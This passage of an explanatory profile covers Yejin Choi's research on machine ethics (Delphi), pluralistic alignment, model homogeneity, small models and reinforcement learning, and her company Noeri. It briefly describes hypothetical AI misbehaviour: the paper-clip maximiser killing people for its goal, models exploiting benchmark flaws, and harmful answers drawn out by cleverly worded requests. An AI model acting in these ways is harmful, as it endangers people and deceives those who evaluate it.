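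The journal version adds a more ambitious system, Delphi-Hybrid, which combines Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Faced with "mass genocide for greater good", it breaks the phrase into parts and collects a judgement on each. Delphi approves of "achieve a greater good" and condemns "mass genocide". The system also rewords the phrase, uses COMET to infer likely consequences, and applies Gert's rules. It then looks for the most coherent set of judgements by maximising

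$$\sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{(i,j)} x_{ij} \qquad \text{where } x_{ij} \le 2 - x_i - x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the system keeps judgement $i$ and 0 if it drops it, and $w_i$ is the weight of that judgement. The second sum covers pairs that contradict each other. If the system keeps both judgements in a pair, $x_{ij}$ must be 0, and otherwise it can be 1. Dropping a judgement of weight 1 therefore loses one point but can gain a point for every contradiction it removes. A majority vote among the remaining judgements gives the final verdict, which in this case is negative.

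Delphi-Hybrid did 3.7 per cent better than Delphi on difficult questions from the demo and 2 per cent worse on ordinary ones from the Norm Bank. These differences are small given how much complexity the hybrid system adds. The more useful gain is that a person can inspect which judgements led to the verdict and change a rule, which partly provides the openness to challenge that Talat and colleagues wanted.

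### Pluralistic alignment

Even with principles added, Delphi still gave one verdict per question. Choi told TIME that alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their creators intend, "assumes that there's one mathematical objective that you can optimize for". She thinks this assumption poorly suits societies where even neighbours of different generations hold very different values. Pluralistic alignment instead means designing AI to reflect a range of human values. Taylor Sorensen, who co-authored the journal version of Delphi, led the group's main paper on the idea, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which distinguishes three kinds of pluralistic alignment.

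Delphi labelled ignoring a phone call from one's parents "rude". If 70 per cent of a population agreed and 30 per cent thought it was fine, the three kinds of model would respond differently.

| Kind | Aim | Response to the phone-call question |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Present the whole range of reasonable answers | Explains why many people find it rude and why others do not |
| Steerable | Faithfully reflect a chosen perspective | Answers as, say, someone who puts duty to parents first |
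| Distributional | Match the spread of answers in a population | Says "rude" about 70 times in 100 and "fine" about 30 times |

The first kind takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable in public debate. For a question $x$, the model's output should equal $W(x)$, the set of all reasonable answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the distributional aim as

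$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where $P_M$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $P_H$ is the share of people in group $g$ who give it. Researchers can only estimate $P_H$ from surveys, so the target itself is uncertain. The same paper points out that each aim needs its own evidence. A model that changes its answer when asked to speak for a Buddhist, for instance, has shown that it reacts to the request, but not that it represents Buddhists accurately.

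Pluralism addresses the complaint that Delphi hid disagreement, but it does less to prevent prejudice. In a region where most people are hostile to Roma, a distributional model would reproduce that hostility in most of its answers about them. An Overton model could exclude such answers as unreasonable, but someone would have to decide what counts as reasonable, and Delphi's designers had hoped to minimise such value judgements.

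### Do language models all give the same answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Choi's group tested whether AI models give varied answers to questions with no single right answer, such as requests for creative writing. The researchers built Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,000 open-ended questions that real users had asked chatbots. They gave 100 of these questions to 25 models and collected 50 answers per question from each model, using settings meant to encourage variety. They then used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were.

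Individual models repeated themselves. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same question was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between pairs ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models gave answers that appeared to fall into two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The authors warned that such uniformity could gradually make people think more alike.

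The study also collected 31,250 human ratings and preferences, with 25 people judging each item. Automated judges, which developers use to train and evaluate chatbots, agreed less with people when the answers were of similar quality and human opinion was divided. A company that relies on these judges for training could therefore eliminate legitimate differences in taste without noticing.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined three of the original study's central results. When they sorted the metaphors about time by what each one compared time to, they did not find two clusters. They also objected to the study's baseline, which compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. They argue that much of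 the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, though some remained under a stricter comparison.

Third, the 2025 paper had called for changes in how developers train models, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. They do not claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real, but their criticisms make the high similarity scores weak evidence of its size, and at least part of the problem seems easier to fix than Choi's group had suggested. However, prompting only helps users who think to ask for variety, and most people who want one metaphor will probably take the first they get.

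### AI risk and the paper-clip problem

Choi's distrust of single objectives also shapes her view of AI risk. In *An A.I. Pioneer on What We Should Really Fear* (2022), an interview with David Marchese of The New York Times, she suggested that people temper their gravest fears about AI. She thought systems that look astonishing from a distance show many flaws up close.

They discussed a well-known thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible kills people because they are in the way or contain useful material. Choi said that some people "naïvely think" a rule against killing people would solve the problem. A machine with that rule might destroy all the plants instead. Its designers could forbid that too, but they would never finish listing the things that nobody wants destroyed. People do not need the list, because they understand that no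 quantity of paper clips is worth such damage. Choi makes the same argument against writing common sense down as formal rules.

The argument is convincing about short lists of prohibitions, but less so as a reason to worry less, because a machine could predict that people would condemn an action and still do it. Delphi was built only to make such predictions. Choi and several colleagues later used it to steer an automated player in text-based games away from harmful moves. The safety of such a system depends on both how good the moral model's judgements are and how firmly it controls the player.

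Choi is also sceptical of the usual method of correcting chatbots, in which people rate answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. She told TIME that it was "a sort of patchwork or whack-a-mole at scale", because a cleverly worded request could still get a harmful response.

### Honours

In October 2022 the MacArthur Foundation named Choi one of that year's 25 fellows. The award, often called the "genius grant", gives each recipient $800,000 to spend as they like. The foundation cited her use of NLP to build systems that can understand language and make inferences about the world, a description that fits COMET better than Delphi.

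In 2023, TIME included Choi in its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Its profile emphasised her research on how human and artificial intelligence differ, including a prize-winning paper she co-wrote on whether AI systems could pick the winning captions in New Yorker cartoon contests and explain the jokes. It also covered her work on moral norms and her case for plural values. In 2024 she became a senior fellow of AI2050, a programme run by the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences that funds research on making AI beneficial to society.

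Her second TIME listing came on 28 August 2025, in the "Thinkers" category. The Asia Business Daily's *TIME Names Two Korean-American Women Among 100 Most Influential People in AI* (2025) calls it her second consecutive year, but the World Economic Forum's biography, *Yejin Choi*, gives the years as 2023 and 2025. This time the magazine credited her with drawing attention to the limits of large language models and to the control of AI by a handful of companies, and with exploring small language models as an alternative.

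## Stanford, NVIDIA and Noeri

Choi left both of her Seattle jobs in 2024, after ten years at the University of Washington and more than six at Ai2. In a farewell note to her university colleagues, reported by GeekWire, she called the place "a literal paradise" but described herself as "adventure-seeking by nature". She wrote that after long hesitation she had decided to see a different world, "even if it turns out to be a mistake". She had not yet settled on her next post. In a Stanford interview in January 2025, she traced her taste for risk to her childhood in South Korea, where she was fascinated by a competition for flying wooden aeroplanes, although one of the organisers thought girls should not take part.

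By the end of 2024, Choi had written on her Washington web page that she was a senior director at NVIDIA and would join Stanford in 2025. Stanford HAI (2025) announced the appointment on 16 January and described the NVIDIA post as current, so the two jobs overlapped. Her later web page dates the Stanford chair from 2024, perhaps because she accepted it then. She later became a distinguished scientist at NVIDIA. Her biography on Noeri's site does not give the date she left NVIDIA.

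She told her Stanford interviewer that current language models were "excessively large, expensive, and limited to the few tech companies capable of building them". She wanted to design models that needed less data and computing power, a practical application of her earlier argument about scaling. Much of the research behind this work had begun in Seattle.

### Getting more out of small models

A small language model is one that a university laboratory or an ordinary company can afford to train or run. The term has no agreed size limit, but the models below have between 770 million and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3.

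One way to train a good small model is distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". This normally requires a good teacher, which brings back the dependence on large companies. *Impossible Distillation* (2024), by Jung, West and colleagues, including Choi, instead used weak teachers from the GPT-2 generation, which could not paraphrase a sentence on request. But when such a model continues the same passage many times, some of the continuations mean nearly the same thing. The team generated many continuations, used automatic filters to keep pairs that matched in meaning but differed in wording, and trained a 770-million-parameter student on those pairs. The student beat models distilled from ChatGPT, and sometimes ChatGPT itself, at paraphrasing and summarising sentences.

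The method relied heavily on its filters, which limits its use. Software can check fairly well whether two sentences mean the same thing, but it would have much more trouble picking out sound legal advice from a large collection written by amateurs.

In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), Liu, Han and colleagues, again including Choi, used small models to steer a large one without changing its parameters. A language model gives every possible next word a score. The method takes a small model that has had extra training and an identical one that has not, and adds the difference between their scores to those of the large model:

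$$P(\text{word}) \propto \exp\left(s_{\text{large}} + s_{\text{trained}} - s_{\text{untrained}}\right)$$

If the extra training made the small model more likely to produce a word, the method makes the large model more likely to produce it too. Using small models with 7 billion parameters, the researchers closed 88 per cent of the performance gap between the plain version of Llama 2 70B and the version Meta had trained as a chatbot. But the method needs the large model's word scores, and companies that sell access to their models often reveal few or none of them.

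Small laboratories also lack good training data. Choi was one of about 50 co-authors on *OpenThoughts* (2025), an open project to work out how to build training data for models that reason step by step. The group ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments and released 1.2 million examples. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 53 per cent on the 2025 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, about 15 percentage points more than a model of the same size that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled from its own R1. The group also found that the highest-scoring model does not always produce the best training data. QwQ-32B produced better examples than R1, although R1 scored higher on some of the tests. Because the paper has so many authors, it is hard to tell from it what Choi herself contributed.

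### How far practice can take a model

Distillation trains a model to copy worked answers, while reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and rewards it for good ones. In mathematics and programming, software can check the answers, so nobody has to write or grade them. Choi co-authored two papers on this kind of training that were released within days of each other in July 2025 and whose findings seem at first to conflict.

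The more optimistic is *Scaling Up RL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA. They took a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, and trained it for an unusually long time on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and following instructions. The method builds on one called group relative policy optimisation. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives the score

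$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

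Long runs of this training tend to stall, and a model can narrow too early to a few approaches. A common safeguard is to penalize the model for moving away from a frozen earlier copy of itself, but as the model improves, the penalty increasingly limits further gains. Liu and colleagues kept a mild penalty and replaced the frozen copy from time to time with the current model so that training could continue. The final model scored higher than the starting model by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

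*The Invisible Leash*, by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, asks whether such gains are new abilities. Choi is a co-author, as is Ximing Lu, who also worked on the NVIDIA paper. Their theoretical argument starts from the ideal result of training with a reward $r$ and a drift penalty of strength $\beta$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

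Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$. The reward multiplies that probability, so a probability of zero stays zero. Training can therefore make a rare answer common, but cannot produce one that the original model would never give. Replacing the frozen copy does not change this, since it only repeats the multiplication.

Real language models hardly ever give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the argument matters only if models can't reach very unlikely answers in practice. The researchers tested this by having the original models and versions trained with the NVIDIA group's method answer the same questions many times. The trained versions were more often right on the first try. Given many tries, they found some correct answers that the originals had missed, but they missed more that the originals had found.

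An invented example with two problems shows how both results can hold.

| | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | Average on one try | Solved at least once in 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | A and, with 99% probability, B |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | A only |

The average nearly triples, but the model can no longer reach an answer it used to find. The training is worth having for someone who asks once and wants a correct reply, but a scientist looking for an answer nobody has thought of may be worse off. Most of the evidence comes from small models, so neither paper settles how far the method can go with larger ones. According to the second paper's subtitle, such training "may or may not" escape its origin.

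### Advice to governments

Choi briefed the United Nations Security Council on 24 September 2025, during South Korea's presidency. She said that progress in AI was too concentrated in a few companies and countries, and she asked the members to invest in alternatives to ever-larger models. She also said that the leading systems served many languages other than English poorly and reflected narrow cultural assumptions. These were her own views, and they follow from her research on small models and pluralistic alignment. Her speech focused more on the direction of research funding than on controlling military AI, the Council's more usual concern.

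Choi was a member of the writing group for the first *International AI Safety Report*, the work of 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Published in January 2025, the report reviews what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and ways to reduce them, but makes no policy recommendations. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may impose useless rules if they act before they have enough evidence, but may be unprepared if they wait for it.

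*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, which Bommasani, Arora and colleagues published in *Science* that July, partly addresses this problem. Its 20 authors, including Choi, argue that policy should help to produce evidence as well as follow it. Governments could encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, track harm after release and protect outside researchers who look for faults. These measures make sense whether the risks turn out to be large or small, which probably made it easier for the group to agree on them. They are less useful for decisions that cannot wait for better data. Neither document shows how Choi herself would weigh those risks, but her 2022 interviews suggest less alarm about extreme risks than Bengio has expressed.

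### What Noeri sells

Choi and Guestrin founded Noeri in May 2026, according to Kim's *Noeri AI* (2026). Guestrin directs Stanford's AI laboratory and had started six companies before Noeri, one of which Apple bought. The founders raised $110 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. NVIDIA, Cisco and Snowflake took part as strategic investors, which usually want a business connection as well as a financial return. Noeri did not disclose its valuation, and Dina gives no figure for NVIDIA's stake.

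Noeri's software monitors how a company's AI system works and suggests improvements. An insurer, for example, might use an expensive model to read claims, check them against the policy and draft replies. The software could find that a cheaper model reads the claims just as well, or that different instructions improve the drafts. It would propose the change with an explanation, and an employee would accept or reject it, much as programmers review each other's code. When it is worthwhile, the software can also train new models on the company's own work. Customers keep ownership of their data and of whatever they build.

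Noeri also promises to measure quality and cost on the customer's own tasks rather than on public benchmarks. That makes sense coming from Choi, whose group spent years finding out how models exploit flaws in benchmarks. The approach will make it hard for outsiders to compare Noeri with its competitors.

The best-known evidence for the approach comes from a microbiology and immunology team at Stanford that wanted to spend less on OpenAI's models. Citing Choi's interview with Bloomberg, Wheatley (2026) reports in *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve* that Choi and Guestrin developed a small model that learned how to use OpenAI's older models. To their surprise, the combination did better on the team's projects than the more advanced GPT-5.

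The result is plausible, since COMET had beaten GPT-3 in much the same way. But the account comes from the founders and covers only one team, and they give no scores, costs or description of the tasks. They also do not say whether GPT-5 received comparable tuning or just a plain request. By the time Noeri launched, GPT-5 was no longer OpenAI's strongest model.

The company's scientific ambitions are harder to judge. Noeri wants its systems to form hypotheses, run experiments and learn from the results, including in the search for new molecules and proteins. *The Invisible Leash* gives a reason for caution, because a model that only practises may become more reliable at what it could already do and less likely to try anything else. Experiments, however, can give the system information that no model contained. Noeri's founding team includes Lu, who co-wrote *The Invisible Leash*, and Jaehun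 Jung, the first author of *Impossible Distillation*, so the company presumably knows the problem well.

### One intelligence or many

The founders present Noeri as an alternative to a single superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. They write on the company's site that if a few owners control such a system, its "blind spots become the world's blind spots". In the essay that Wheatley quotes, they compare a centralised AI to a consultant who also advises all of a company's competitors, can change the terms at will and can never join the staff.

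One argument is that if everybody relies on the same system, its mistakes happen everywhere at once, and nobody has a different system that might reveal them. The other is that the owner of a system everyone needs can set the price and the rules.

The argument about error holds only if the many systems differ, and separate ownership does not guarantee that. Noeri's customers can build on both open and proprietary models, but a thousand companies that start from the same few models will probably inherit some of the same faults. Choi's own "hivemind" study supported this concern, though its critics left the size of the effect uncertain.

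Having many systems also does not mean having many owners. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, suggest that artificial general intelligence may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. One company could own such a society. They add that people will have to learn to govern these networks, so replacing one mind with many does not remove the problem of control.

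The most serious worry about Noeri's future is safety. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, acknowledges that many AI safety thinkers would prefer a smaller number of models under tight control. Regulators can inspect a handful of laboratories, but hardly thousands of companies whose systems change every week. The sums are also unfavourable. If each of 1,000 independent systems had a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a year, the chance of at least one failure would be

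$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

How much this matters depends on how serious the failure could be. If an insurer might send out wrong letters, a thousand separate systems are better than one that makes the same mistake for every insurer in the country. But if one badly supervised system could help somebody make a biological weapon, having a thousand systems is dangerous even if the other 999 owners are careful.

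Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer who was not writing about Noeri, thinks concentrated power is the greater risk. He expects accidents and malicious uses in a plural world, as with earlier technologies, but argues that wide access also strengthens defenders against attacks. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026), he adds that plural societies have historically been more resilient, and that anyone who thinks AI is different must supply very strong evidence.

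His historical point is a good argument against a permanent monopoly. His argument about the burden of proof is less convincing, because if the pessimists are right, the evidence he asks for might be the disaster itself. His comparison with the printing press and mobile phones also leaves out technologies such as nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have tried hard to prevent. Defenders benefit from wide access only if they can repair weaknesses about as fast as attackers find them, and their ability to do so will differ between fields such as software and biology.

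Noeri's own safeguard is that an employee approves each change, unlike with an AI that rewrites itself unsupervised. This should catch many ordinary mistakes. It will work better for a new instruction, which a reviewer can read in a minute, than for a newly trained model, whose parameters nobody can read that way, so the reviewer must rely on tests. A long series of changes can also add up to something no reviewer would have approved in one step, and people who have accepted 200 good suggestions may not look closely at the next one.

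The founders have a financial interest in the argument, since Noeri earns money if companies build their own AI instead of renting it from the largest laboratories. NVIDIA also stands to gain, because companies that train and run their own models need chips. Choi had raised the question of ownership by 2023, three years before Noeri existed, so she did not invent her position to suit the company. But the founders' comparison with the consultant can apply to Noeri too, which will also advise competing firms. A customer could test the promise of ownership by asking whether its system would keep running and improving after it stopped paying Noeri.
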